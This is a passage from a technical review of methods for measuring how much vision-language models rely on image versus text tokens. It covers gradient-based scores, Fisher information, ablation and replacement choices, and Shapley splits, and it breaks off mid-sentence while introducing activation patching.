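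Attention also breaks conservation, for a different reason. It multiplies token vectors by attention weights that the model computes from the same vectors. The simplest case is a product of two numbers, *f* = *uv*. With *u* = 2 and *v* = 3, the output is 6. Setting either number to zero would remove the whole output, so gradient × input assigns 6 to each, and the scores add up to 12 instead of 6.

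In an attention head, a softmax turns the tokens' matching scores into attention weights. Ali and colleagues assume that the weighted averages of the matching scores and the token vectors are zero. The total attribution of the head's inputs then differs from that of its outputs by twice a term that contains the covariance between matching scores and token vectors. This covariance is unlikely to be zero, since the matching scores depend on the vectors. Some heads can therefore count too much in the final attribution and others too little.

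The addition on the main path is less of a problem for totals. *XAI for Transformers* builds on a family of methods that pass a fixed amount of "relevance" backwards through a network. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which uses such a method, proves that addition preserves the total but notes that the individual values may explode. If the values grow while the total stays the same, large positive values must be cancelling large negative ones. Taking absolute values before summing would then inflate the total.

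Ali and colleagues also compared total scores with outputs in two trained models, one that classified the sentiment of movie reviews and one that recognised handwritten digits from small image regions. The totals from gradient × input did not track the outputs well. For the digits, the two were almost anticorrelated, so the total tended to be lower when the model was more confident in its answer.

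The order of the scores was still informative. In another test, Ali and colleagues recorded the probability of the correct class as they added regions or words to an empty input, from the highest score to the lowest. Gradient × input reached 0.942 for the digits (higher is better), compared with 0.324 for a random order. For the movie reviews, the figures were 0.847 and 0.664.

Gradient × input can therefore rank the parts of an input usefully even when the sum of their scores is meaningless, but an attribution ratio between image and text is calculated from such sums. The good rankings also may not carry over to a mixture of image and text tokens, because each of these tests used only one kind of input, whose vectors probably had similar lengths.

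### Large gradients at the first token

Position can also distort a ratio. Chen and colleagues studied two small language models they had trained, along with Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. They measured the gradient of the training loss with respect to the normalised inputs to each attention sublayer. In each layer, they divided the first token's gradient norm by the average norm over the next 31 tokens. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100.

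They trace this to attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention from the rest of the sequence even when they carry little information. The first token is usually one. If token *t* gives token *s* the attention weight *a*ₜₛ, the gradient with respect to the value vector of *s* is the sum over all *t* of *a*ₜₛ times the gradient at the output for *t*. A token that hundreds of others attend to therefore receives gradients from all of them.

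The gradients of keys and values support this explanation. Both spike at the first token, and the spike is larger for values. The first token can attend only to itself, so its query changes nothing and has a gradient of exactly zero.

The first token also tends to have an extremely long unnormalised vector, so RMSNorm strongly shrinks its gradient before it returns to the main path. Chen and colleagues compared the size of the main-path gradient before and after adding the gradient returned by each attention sublayer. In most layers the size barely changed, even where the gradient at the normalised copy was very large. The first token's gradient could therefore be huge at the normalised copy and much more ordinary on the main path of the same layer.

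Chen and colleagues propose that models learn long first-token vectors partly because the length limits these gradients. To test this, they trained models with an extra step that weakens the gradients passing through small value vectors. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the median ratio fell from about 40 to 5.6. The first token's vector became much shorter, while the attention sinks remained. Changing only the gradients during training, and not how the model computes its output, shortened the vector similarly. This is good evidence that gradients can influence vector length as well as be influenced by it, at least for the first token.

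In many prompts, the first token is a text token, so a gradient sink there would raise the text's total. Suppose a prompt has 24 text tokens, and the first has a gradient norm of 40 while the others each have a norm of 1. The text's total is 63, compared with 24 if every norm were 1, and the first token accounts for 63% of it. In the PaliGemma prompts that Shanbhag and colleagues used, the image tokens came first, so a similar concentration could raise the image's total instead.

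No one has measured either effect in vision-language models. Chen and colleagues studied only text models and say the mechanism may not transfer to multimodal ones. They also summed gradients over batches of text, whereas an attribution usually starts from the logit of one answer. The factor of 10 to 100 may therefore not apply to attributions.

### When a longer vector does score higher

Long image token vectors inflate gradient × input if the output responds to the vector in a locally linear way, meaning that small changes in length change the output in proportion. Dunefsky and Cohan describe the basic case of a linear model, where the gradient is the same everywhere and its dot product with the input equals the output. The gradient norm then doesn't depend on the vector's length, while gradient × input grows with it.

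Without the division by length, the output in the two-token example is *a* · (48, 36) + *a* · (0.8, 0.6) = 36.6. Both gradients equal *a*, which has a norm of 1. Gradient × input is 36 for the image and 0.6 for the text, a ratio of 60, which equals the ratio of the vectors' lengths. The scores are correct here because setting the image vector to zero would lower the output by 36.

Vector length can also matter when several tokens share one divisor. If a classifier averages all token vectors before normalising the average, long vectors dominate its direction. A linear classifier trained on unnormalised internal vectors also responds to length.

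Inside a pre-norm language model, each token has its own normalization divisor, so this kind of inflation is less likely. Doubling the length of the image token vectors at the input tests whether the output, for a particular model and prompt, is closer to depending on them linearly or only on their direction. Their contribution doubles in the linear case, and the output stays the same if only direction matters.

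## Fisher information and the size of a small change

Fisher information measures how sensitive the whole next-token distribution is to a small change, rather than just one logit, which is useful when several answers are acceptable. But it is quadratic in the gradient, so it squares the effect of a difference in vector length.

### Deriving the matrix

Let *x* be one token's vector, with the rest of the input fixed, and let *p*(*y*|*x*) be the probability the model gives to next token *y*. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to *x* is *s*ᵧ = ∇ log *p*(*y*|*x*). The Fisher matrix is the average of its outer product with itself:

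*F* = E[*s*ᵧ*s*ᵧᵀ] = Σ *p*(*y*|*x*) *s*ᵧ*s*ᵧᵀ, summed over all *y*.

The average uses the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't require a correct answer.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence after a shift *δ* is

KL = Σ *p*(*y*|*x*) [log *p*(*y*|*x*) − log *p*(*y*|*x* + *δ*)].

For a small shift, log *p*(*y*|*x* + *δ*) is about log *p*(*y*|*x*) + *s*ᵧ · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*H*ᵧ*δ*, where *H*ᵧ contains the second derivatives of the log-probability. Probabilities always sum to 1, so their first derivatives sum to zero, and the average of *s*ᵧ is zero. The first-order term therefore disappears. The second derivatives of the probabilities also sum to zero. Since *H*ᵧ equals the second derivative of *p* divided by *p*, minus *s*ᵧ*s*ᵧᵀ, its average is −*F*. This leaves

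KL ≈ ½ *δ*ᵀ*Fδ*.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a first-order attribution of the change in the distribution would always be zero, because the divergence has its minimum at *δ* = 0. It also shows that *F* is the exact second derivative of the divergence at that point, even though computing *F* takes only first derivatives of the network.

Suppose there are two possible answers, "two" and "three". Let *p* be the probability of "two" and *g* the gradient of the difference between the two logits. The Fisher information matrix is then *F* = *p*(1 − *p*)*gg*ᵀ, and its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is *p*(1 − *p*)‖*g*‖². The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09 at *p* = 0.9 and about 0.001 at *p* = 0.999. It is the same for every token in a prompt, so it cancels in a ratio of image to text within that prompt. If traces are averaged over many prompts before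 dividing, the factor remains, and prompts with *p* near 0.5 will dominate the result.

### Other matrices called Fisher information

Most work on Fisher information in machine learning takes derivatives with respect to the model's weights, often to improve training. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026), for example, splits the Fisher information of a weight into a sum over the tokens of a generated response. Each term measures how sensitive one next-token prediction is to that weight, not to an input token.

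Another variant, the "empirical Fisher", uses the answer in the dataset instead of averaging over the model's probabilities. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) notes that people often call this matrix the Fisher by mistake. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) shows that it can distort the curvature that training methods are meant to follow.

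In the two-answer case with *p* = 0.9, the true trace for a single prompt is 0.09‖*g*‖². Using only the observed answer gives 0.01‖*g*‖² if that answer is "two", which is nine times too low, and 0.81‖*g*‖² if it is "three", which is nine times too high. The image-to-text ratio is still correct here because both traces change by the same factor, but it may be wrong when there are more than two possible answers. For example, if the dataset's answer is "several" and the image only moves probability between "two" and "three", the image gets a score of zero.

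*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) argues that the two matrices behave alike once a model is confident and correct. Both approach zero, but at different rates. At *p* = 0.999, the matrix computed from the observed answer "two" has a trace about 1,000 times smaller than that of the true Fisher matrix.

According to the same paper, the true Fisher matrix takes too much compute to use in training, because it needs several backward passes per example. The compute is more manageable for attribution on a few hundred prompts. The trace equals the average of ‖*s*ᵧ‖², so an analyst can estimate it by sampling answers from the model, running one backward pass for each, and averaging the squared gradient norms. *Fisher-IRG* (Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) instead keeps only the most probable next tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1.

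### The square of the length

When the model uses only the normalised copy of a token's vector, each *s*ᵧ falls as 1/‖*x*‖, so *F*, which is quadratic in *s*ᵧ, falls as 1/‖*x*‖². If an image token's vector has length 60, a text token's has length 1, and turning either by the same angle has the same effect, then the trace of *F* is 3,600 times as large for the text token as for the image token.

For the four models in which Li and colleagues measured vector lengths, the largest scale gap was 66, which gives a factor of about 4,400 when squared. GLM-4.1V's gap of 5.7 gives a factor of about 33. Squaring also magnifies errors in the gap. In LLaVA-1.5, the gap is 37 or 48 depending on how the text average is taken, so the factor is about 1,370 or 2,300.

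Even a large number of image tokens doesn't offset their smaller Fisher traces. With 576 image tokens of length 60 and 24 text tokens of length 1, all equally sensitive to a change in direction, the image traces sum to 576/3,600 = 0.16 and the text traces to 24, so the image's share is 0.7%. As with gradient norms, updates in a real model reduce the effect. At a layer where the lengths differ by a factor of 12, length accounts for a factor of 144 in the traces.

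Liu and colleagues show that if *δ* has a fixed small length *ε* and a random direction, the expected divergence is *ε*² tr(*F*)/(2*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in the vector. Comparing traces therefore means comparing the effects of steps of equal length. A step of length 0.1 at right angles to the vector turns a text token of length 1 by 5.7 degrees, but an image token of length 60 by only 0.1 degrees.

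### Fisher Scope

Liu and colleagues use this theory in an attribution method called Fisher Scope. A matrix *W* converts the model's final vector into logits, and the Fisher matrix for that vector is *W*ᵀ(diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ)*W*, where *p* is the list of next-token probabilities. Its leading eigenvector, *u*₁, is the direction in which a small shift of the final vector changes the prediction most. A token's score is ‖*u*₁ᵀ*J*‖, where *J* is the Jacobian of the final vector with respect to the token's vector. Computing the score takes a single backward pass.

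Using one direction discards much of the trace. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, *u*₁ accounted on average for 37% of the trace at the final vector, and the top ten directions accounted for 65%. But adding up to 256 directions hardly improved the test results.

The test used six language models and two text-only tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German. Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 or 20% of tokens with zeros and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on the passages, the combined score was −1.32 for Fisher Scope, −1.30 for the gradient norm and −0.26 for random tokens, where lower is better. Fisher Scope had a better average than both integrated gradients and a version of gradient × input in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task, by 0.02 to 0.11. The exception was Gemma-3 4B on translation, where integrated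 gradients scored −1.34 and Fisher Scope scored −1.20.

These results support using Fisher Scope to rank text tokens, whose vectors tend to have similar lengths, but they don't show that it can compare images with text. Fisher Scope measures change per unit of vector length, so under normalised reading a scale gap of 60 lowers image scores by a factor of 60. The score is a norm, and squaring it would make that factor 3,600. Two analysts could therefore both report a "Fisher" ratio for the same model and differ by a factor of 60 just because one of them squared the norm.

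### No common unit for images and text

Correcting for length would not make the trace comparable between image and text tokens. The trace measures output change per unit step, and we have no basis for treating a unit step in an image vector as equivalent to one in a text vector.

Image tokens can shift slightly, but a text token can change only by switching to another row of the embedding table. Two rows of length 1 are √(2 − 2*c*) apart, where *c* is their cosine similarity. That distance is 1 for fairly similar rows with *c* = 0.5, and 1.41 for unrelated rows with *c* = 0. Changing one word therefore often moves the vector by about its own length, while the trace describes steps far too small to reach any other word.

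Like text tokens, image tokens can't move in every direction. If the vision encoder's vectors have 1,024 entries and the language model's have 4,096, small changes to the picture can move an image token in at most 1,024 independent directions. The trace of the Fisher information matrix still gives the remaining directions equal weight.

In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a projector of about 50 million parameters between a frozen vision encoder and GLM-5.2, a frozen language model with 743 billion parameters. They subtracted the mean embedding and found each image token's highest cosine similarity with any row of the vocabulary. The average was 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors of the same lengths. Image tokens in this model are therefore about as close to their nearest words as chance would predict, which gives little basis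 for using those words to convert between image and text.

The image tokens still carried usable information. A simple classifier could separate objects from background in the projector's output with an AUC of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The cosine similarity between the average image and text vectors rose with depth, from 0.02 at the input to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at the last layer. The two groups remained largely separable even there, so taking gradients at a late layer doesn't guarantee a common unit. These results come from one encoder family with mostly single training runs, and models whose language weights also adapt to images could behave differently.

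### Equal steps with unequal effects

Even within one kind of token, the length of a step is a poor guide to its effect. Lee and colleagues took the image tokens covering a dog and added a vector 0.2 times as long as those tokens' average vector length at that layer. When the vector pointed in a direction they had computed for "cat", the logit of "cat" overtook that of "dog" in at least 22 of 24 combinations of image and layer. A random vector of the same length changed the outcome in at most one. The same procedure changed at most one of 12 cases in three smaller Qwen3 systems, so a direction that matters in one model may have no clear counterpart in another.

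Tanvir and Zhong studied this more systematically, in language models and vision models separately. They paired each sentence or image with variants that kept its meaning and variants that changed it. For a sentence about a council approving a library, for example, one variant might be a paraphrase and another might replace "approved" with "rejected". At each layer, they looked for a meaning-preserving variant and a meaning-changing variant that moved the internal vector by distances within 10% of each other. They then divided the divergence caused by the meaning-changing variant by the divergence caused by the meaning-preserving one.

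| Model | Matched pairs with a ratio of at least 2 | Layers with such pairs | Median ratio among those pairs, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 24.1% | 32 of 32 | 2.03–16.99 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.6% | 27 of 28 | 2.84–7.57 |
| LLaMA-3 | 5.8% | 22 of 32 | 2.03–4.27 |
| Gemma | 17.1% | 28 of 28 | 2.40–187.50 |
| ViT-B/16 (vision) | 11.1% | 12 of 12 | 2.43–3.59 |

The medians include only pairs with a ratio of at least 2, so they don't describe a typical pair. Gemma's median of 187.50 comes from six pairs at layer 26, where the paraphrases had almost no effect, so the denominator was tiny. Gemma's next highest median is 10.91. The percentages are more informative, but they may understate how often equal distances have unequal effects because they exclude pairs in which the paraphrase had the larger effect.

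Tanvir and Zhong also used Fisher matrices to find 16 directions that respond more to changes of meaning than to paraphrases. In the language models, copying only those components from a sentence with a different meaning caused an average divergence of 3.79, while copying everything else caused 2.04. When they instead chose 16 directions by how the vectors varied, without using the model's output, those directions barely overlapped with the Fisher directions. The average cosine in the language models was 0.056 to 0.071, compared with about 0.05 for two random sets of 16 directions in vectors of 4,096 entries. How much the vectors vary along a direction therefore doesn't reveal how much the prediction depends on that variation, or the reverse.

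Tanvir and Zhong caution that distances and divergences need not be comparable between their language and vision models. The language models output next words, while the vision models output image classes. A vision-language model removes this difference because it has one output for both inputs, but the units are still unequal.

### Weighting by natural variation

A more comparable quantity gives each token steps of the size and direction that occur in its own modality. Suppose *δ* has a mean of zero and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry of the vector varies and which entries vary together. Since *δ*ᵀ*Fδ* is the trace of *Fδδ*ᵀ, and the average of *δδ*ᵀ is Σ, the expected divergence is

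E[½ *δ*ᵀ*Fδ*] = ½ tr(*F*Σ).

This value doesn't depend on the scale of the vector, because storing the vector at *c* times its length divides *F* by *c*² and multiplies Σ by *c*². The formula follows from the expansion, but it is not an established attribution score, and there seem to be no published tests of it on vision-language models.

The model with two equally influential tokens, whose vectors have lengths 60 and 1, shows the difference. If its output of 1.2 is the logit of "two" minus the logit of "three", then *p* is about 0.77 and *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.178. Suppose each vector naturally varies by 20% of its length in both directions.

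| | Image token | Text token |
|---|---|---|
| Vector length | 60 | 1 |
| tr(*F*) | 0.0000316 | 0.114 |
| Standard deviation in each direction | 12 | 0.2 |
| ½ tr(*F*Σ) | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |

The traces differ by a factor of 3,600, but the expected divergences are equal because the example assumes the same relative variation for both vectors. If the image vector varied by only 10% of its length, its score would be a quarter of the text's. If it varied only in length, not in direction, its score would be zero.

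The result is still accurate only for small changes. Changing the direction of either vector from (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0) lowers the logit difference to 0.6 and gives a true divergence of 0.035, while the approximation gives 0.020. The approximation can also miss the effect entirely, because a vector that already points in the direction that raises the output most gets a score of zero for every choice of Σ.

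Very long vectors cause the opposite error, making the approximation overstate the effect of a replacement. Suppose an analyst estimates Σ from other image tokens, and one of them has length 1,000 and lies at right angles to a token of length 50. The approximation treats the replacement as a turn of 20 radians, but the real turn is about 1.6 radians (90 degrees). Because the estimated effect depends on the square of the turn, it is more than 100 times too large. Image-token lengths in LLaVA-1.5 range from about 10 to 1,000, so a few outliers could determine the image's score.

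What the score measures also depends on the choice of Σ. For images, Σ could describe variation between unrelated photographs, between patches of one photograph, or between copies with different camera noise. If noise moves the vectors a tenth as far as a change of photograph does, basing Σ on noise makes the score 100 times smaller. For text, Σ could cover the whole vocabulary or only words that fit the sentence, such as "cats" in place of "dogs". Using unrelated photographs for the image and close synonyms for the text would bias the comparison towards the image, regardless of how the model uses either input.

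Real alternatives are rarely centered on the current vector *x*. If they have mean *μ* and covariance Σ, the average of *δδ*ᵀ is Σ + (*μ* − *x*)(*μ* − *x*)ᵀ, and leaving out the second term underestimates the effect of replacing *x* with one of them.

Adding up single-token scores ignores that tokens change together. A new photograph changes all 576 image tokens at once. In the two-answer case, if every token has the same score and their effects on the logit difference are perfectly correlated, the joint expected divergence is 576 times the sum of the separate ones. If the effects are uncorrelated, the joint divergence equals the sum. An image-to-text comparison therefore needs one covariance matrix for all image tokens jointly and another for all text tokens. With 576 image tokens of 4,096 entries each, the full image matrix would have about 5.6 trillion entries. Sampling whole alternative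 images and questions avoids storing these matrices, because each sample gives a joint shift *δ* whose dot product with the gradients is easy to compute.

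## Testing reliance by changing the input or the activations

A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, whereas a causal test makes a real change and runs the model again. The usual measure is the drop in the log-probability of a fixed answer. For an answer *a*, an image *I* and a question *q*, the drop after replacing the image with *Ĩ* is

Δ = log *p*(*a* | *I*, *q*) − log *p*(*a* | *Ĩ*, *q*).

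If the probability of "two" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, its log probability drops by log 3, or about 1.10. The same formula works for a changed question or a changed vector inside the model. It doesn't use gradients or vector lengths, so a difference in scale between image and text tokens can distort the result only through the choice of replacement.

The analyst has to score the same answer in both runs. Scoring the model's own answer shows what that answer depended on, while scoring the correct answer shows whether the image helps the model answer correctly. The two scores can change in opposite directions, for example when removing the image makes the model's wrong answer, "three", less likely and the correct answer, "two", more likely. When an answer has several tokens, the analyst supplies them to the model in order and adds up their log-probabilities.

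The drop depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A fall from 0.009 to 0.003 also gives 1.10, even though the model would hardly ever have given that answer. It therefore helps to also report how often the model's top answer changes.

### Withholding or swapping the image

The easiest test is to ask the model the same question without the image, which requires no access to its internals. This test supports the claim that the model needed the image to reach its answer. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) used it to check their tasks in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. Qwen3-VL-4B located a coloured shape correctly in all 400 synthetic pictures, but its accuracy fell to 24% without the image, about what guessing among four positions would give. On photographs, its accuracy at identifying the relative position of two objects fell from 85.1% to 26.4%.

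The size of the fall also depends on how well the model can use images. Singla and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions from 540 images alone, so that the wording would reveal less about the answers. Phi-4 Multimodal answered 49.8% of the original questions correctly but only 10.0% of the new ones. Withholding the image can therefore lower its accuracy by at most 10 points on the new questions, even though they depend more on the image. A small fall may mean that a model ignores images or that it interprets them poorly.

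Some tests replace the picture with an empty one instead of removing it. In *How Do VLMs Fail?*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced photographs with plain grey or random noise and asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B questions from GQA, a dataset of multi-step questions about photographs. On questions that offer two alternatives, such as whether a chain is black or yellow, the model kept 51.1% of its original 89.4% accuracy. That leaves an accuracy of about 46%, no better than choosing at random, though Gupta and colleagues take the result as support for the view that the model answers these questions mostly from language. For yes-or-no questions that check a property or relation, the same calculation gives about 37%, which is below chance. The empty pictures may have pushed the model towards "no", in which case they weren't neutral.

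Swapping in another photograph supports a stronger claim. If a photograph of three dogs changes the answer from "two" to "three", the answer depends on the number of dogs in the picture. The second photograph should differ in little else, because otherwise the background could have caused the change. For questions about left and right, Salazar and colleagues flipped each photograph horizontally, which reverses the correct answer but keeps the same objects and colours.

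The matching test for text changes a word in the question so that a different answer becomes correct. Using random text is a weaker test. In the robot experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a random sentence lowered one policy's success, but the policies rarely went for a different object when the instruction named one.

### Choosing what replaces the tokens

Deleting the image tokens shortens the sequence and shifts the positions of the text, so most tests replace the image tokens instead. The drop in the model's score then measures the effect of using that particular replacement rather than the real input.

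A black picture passes through the vision encoder and the projector, so the model could receive its tokens in normal use. But the picture still has content, and a model asked how many dogs it shows can reasonably answer "none". The drop in the score for "two" then combines lost evidence for two dogs with new evidence for no dogs.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, gave black frames to a driving model that chooses a navigation command and writes out its reasoning. They trained one version to reason before deciding and another to decide first. The black frame lowered the log-probability of the correct command by 0.25 in the version that reasons first and by 1.27 in the version that decides first. They caution that the score measures an association between visual input and confidence in the decision, not a strictly causal contribution.

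Replacing the frame with a black one is an intervention, so its effect on the output is causal, but it is unclear whether the effect comes from losing the road scene or from receiving an unusual input. Lin and colleagues argue that any bias from the unusual input is constant and doesn't affect the ranking of the versions. That holds only if both versions react to black frames in the same way, which they may not, because they were trained differently.

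*Tracing the Evidence* uses padding tokens, which normally make the sequences in a batch equally long. Models usually exclude padding from attention. If a test leaves it visible, the model processes a vector it may have had little training on. A padding token's embedding is also a row of the embedding table, so in an image position it typically has the norm of a text token.

A token replaced with a zero vector doesn't stay empty. RMSNorm maps zero to zero, so in a layer without bias terms the token's query, key and value are also zero. A zero query gives every key the same score, so the token attends equally to itself and every token before it, and after one layer its vector contains the average of their values. Other tokens may also still attend to the position, because a zero key gives a score of 0, which is not the lowest possible score.

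Another option is to replace a token with the mean vector of its modality. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) define their test for robot policies this way in *Embodied Interpretability*. They argue that this keeps the altered sequence within the range of valid inputs and so avoids the artefacts of zeros. But an average can be unlike every token used to compute it. If image tokens point in very different directions, their mean is much shorter than a typical token, and 576 copies of it don't correspond to any photograph.

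Zhang and colleagues' algorithm also differs from their definition. It replaces randomly chosen parts of the image with a blurred copy. Blurring removes texture and small objects but keeps colours and the rough layout, so the two procedures may give different scores. Readers of such a result should check which replacement the code made.

A real replacement token from another image has a natural length and direction, but it also brings its own content, which might be part of a dog in one draw and sky in the next. Averaging the drop over many draws reduces the effect of any single draw. Taking all the replacement tokens for each draw from one photograph also helps, because patches from 576 different photographs don't form a scene.

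Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, tested four replacements for what the attention and feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B compute for image tokens: the image mean, zeros, Gaussian noise and a random real image token. They started at the first layer and added one layer at a time. Across three benchmarks, the mean preserved accuracy most consistently in the early layers. Zeros and noise reduced accuracy more straight away, particularly on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with images. Real tokens sometimes did as well as the mean, but the result depended on the token drawn.

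Neither zeros nor the mean contains anything about the particular picture, so the extra damage from zeros must come from the unfamiliar vectors. This is a good reason to distrust zeros, but it doesn't prove that the mean measures reliance correctly. Chowdhury and colleagues wanted to skip computation without losing accuracy, so they preferred the replacement that did the least harm. In a test of reliance, however, a replacement may do little harm simply because it leaves information about the picture in place. Theirs did leave some, since the vectors on the main path still carried the projector's output to later layers.

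Comparisons of reliance on image and text are easiest to interpret when the whole image is replaced with other photographs from the same dataset, and the whole question with other questions from it. If replacing each modality with its mean gives a very different split between image and text, the split depends on the replacement as well as the model.

### Noise of equal size

Adding noise to token vectors can produce the same distortion as gradient norms, even though the test uses no gradient. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.0016 to each of a token's 4,096 entries moves every token by about 0.1, whatever the length of its vector. The Fisher trace also describes random steps of equal length, so this test shares its bias towards text.

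Stronger noise doesn't remove the bias. Noise of length 1 is nearly at right angles to the token's vector, so it rotates a text token of length 1 by about 45 degrees but an image token of length 40 by only about 1.4 degrees.

Scaling the noise to each token's length makes the angles equal. Chowdhury and colleagues could use a fixed noise level or set the noise for each entry from its standard deviation among tokens of the same modality, which also adapts to the scale. Even well-scaled noise moves a text token to a point between rows of the embedding table that no wording of the question could produce. Adding noise to the pixels avoids unrealistic vector lengths for image tokens, but words have no equivalent operation.

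### Ablating vectors inside the model

Ablation replaces hidden vectors at a chosen layer, so it can test where the model still needs part of the picture. Gupta and colleagues used the object annotations in GQA to find the image tokens covering the object that mattered for each question. At layer *ℓ*, they replaced those tokens with the average of all image tokens from the same picture,

*μ*(*ℓ*) = (1/*N*) Σ *h*ⱼ(*ℓ*), summed over its *N* image tokens,

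and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer:

Δ(*ℓ*) = log *p*(*a* | *I*, *q*) − log *p*(*a* | *I*, *q*, object tokens set to *μ*(*ℓ*)).

They repeated this for each of the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 3,500 questions, 500 for each of seven reasoning operations, which took 37 runs per question. Each question's score was its largest drop at any layer. When the operation was to find an object, the average score was 0.975 for correct answers and 0.489 for wrong ones. A drop of 0.975 means that the probability of the correct answer fell to about 38% of its original value. For questions about relations between objects, wrong answers had the higher average, 1.116 compared with 0.894 for correct ones. For questions that narrow a set of objects by an attribute, the average was about 0.21 for both correct and wrong answers.

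A low score doesn't mean that the model ignored the picture, because the replacement keeps the picture's average content. It also keeps some of the object's own information, since an object that covers half of the picture supplies half of the tokens in the average. A positive score doesn't by itself show reliance either, because the score is the largest of 36 drops, which tends to be positive even when the changes are random. Gupta and colleagues checked the effect of using the largest drop by using the whole curve across layers instead, and the ranking of the seven operations hardly changed (rank correlation 0.96).

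The choice of replacement mattered more. On questions that offer two alternatives, correct and wrong answers differed by only 0.08 standard deviations when the replacement was the mean, but by 0.43 when it was zero, a nominally significant difference (*p* = 0.04). Gupta and colleagues had classified these questions as answered mainly from language, partly because the ablations showed no effect.

They also blocked attention from the answer position to the object's tokens, one layer at a time. For correctly answered object-finding questions, the largest drop averaged 0.074, compared with 0.975 when they replaced the tokens. The answer position could still attend to the object's tokens at other layers, or get the same information from other tokens that already contained it.

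### Redundancy and interaction

Removing one input underestimates the model's reliance on it when another input carries the same information. Suppose a photograph of two dogs accompanies the prompt "The two dogs on the beach are playing. How many dogs are there?" The model can get the number from either the photograph or the first sentence, so removing only one of them could barely lower the score for "two", while removing both would force the model to guess.

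Layers can also substitute for one another. Chowdhury and colleagues searched for layers in which they could replace the processing of image tokens, once starting from the first layer and once from the last. In the 5% setting, each search aimed to lose no more than 5% of the original accuracy on 100 validation questions. Replacing the processing in both sets of layers together reduced Qwen2.5-VL-3B's test accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, from 77.3% to 18.2%. Some error was likely with only 100 validation questions, but such a large fall suggests that the early and late layers could each compensate when only the other set was replaced.

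Written reasoning copies information from the image into text. If a model describes the road before choosing a command, blacking out the image but keeping the description removes only one copy of that information. When Lin and colleagues kept the image but inserted reasoning that didn't match it, the version that reasons first fell from 72.14% to 11.84% on F1, a measure of accuracy in choosing commands. A test of the image's total effect has to let the model write its reasoning again from the changed image.

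Inputs can also depend on each other. Answering "How many dogs are there?" requires both the question and the photograph. Replacing either one can then reduce performance as much as replacing both. A third run, with both inputs replaced, distinguishes this case from redundancy.

The Shapley split averages each modality's contribution over the two orders of removal. Suppose the log-probability drops by 2 when the image is removed, by 5 when the text is removed and by 6 when both are. If the image is removed first, it accounts for 2 and the text for the remaining 4. If the text is removed first, it accounts for 5 and the image for the remaining 1. The averages are 1.5 for the image and 4.5 for the text, which add up to 6 and give the image a share of 25%.

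In general, the image's contribution is (*D* + *d*ᵢ − *d*ₜ)/2, where *d*ᵢ, *d*ₜ and *D* are the drops for the image, the text and both. The quantity *d*ᵢ + *d*ₜ − *D* measures the interaction. It is positive when the inputs depend on each other and negative when they are redundant. The split divides it evenly, so very different models can receive the same share:

| Image removed | Text removed | Both removed | Interaction | Image contribution | Text contribution | Image share |
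|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | −5 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% |

In the second row, either input is enough for the model, but in the third it needs both. Giving only "50% image" hides this difference, so the three drops should appear next to the share. VTRACE, an attribution method for vision-language models, uses such a split to rescale its token scores.

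Contributions can also be negative, in which case a percentage makes little sense. If the drops are 0 for the image, 7 for the text and 6 for both, the image's contribution is −0.5. This can happen when the photograph without the question makes other answers more likely.

The text's share is also high partly because the question specifies the task. Removing "How many dogs are there?" lowers the probability of "two" even for a model that counts the dogs perfectly, so a large text contribution is not evidence that the model guessed from the wording. An analyst could test for guessing by keeping the question and changing the photograph.

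### Shapley values for single tokens

MM-SHAP, a measure by Parcalabescu and Frank, assigns a Shapley value to each token. It adds up the absolute values within each modality and divides each sum by the total across modalities. With *n* tokens there are 2ⁿ combinations of present and absent tokens, so in practice MM-SHAP estimates the values from a sample of them.

Parcalabescu and Frank (ICLR 2025) found that text contributed more than images in every vision-language decoder and task they tested. On VQA, for example, BakLLaVA's text share was 87%. Images contributed more when the models explained an answer than when they gave one, so the split also depends on which output the analyst scores.

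These shares can differ from the Shapley split between whole modalities, even with the same model and replacements, partly because they use absolute values. Suppose two image tokens have values of 2 and −0.5 and the only text token has 4.5. The signed image total is 1.5 out of 6, or 25%. With absolute values, it is 2.5 out of 7, or 36%.

The number of tokens also affects each modality's share. Suppose an answer needs three image tokens and one text token, and removing any one of them reduces the score to zero. Token-level Shapley values give each token a quarter of the credit, so the image gets 75%. Treating image and text as two units gives each of them 50%. Parcalabescu and Frank limit this effect by using image and text sequences of similar length, but this works only for models with an adjustable number of patches.

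### Patching activations between runs

Activation patching replaces hidden vectors with ones from another run of the same model, so the inserted vectors have realistic lengths and known content. Salazar and colleagues used pairs of images for which the same question has different answers. They ran the model on both images, copied the hidden vectors of one group of tokens from the second run into the first, and then completed the first run. They kept only pairs that the model answered correctly without patching.

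If *x* is the original input, *x̃* the second input and *ỹ* its answer, their restoration score is

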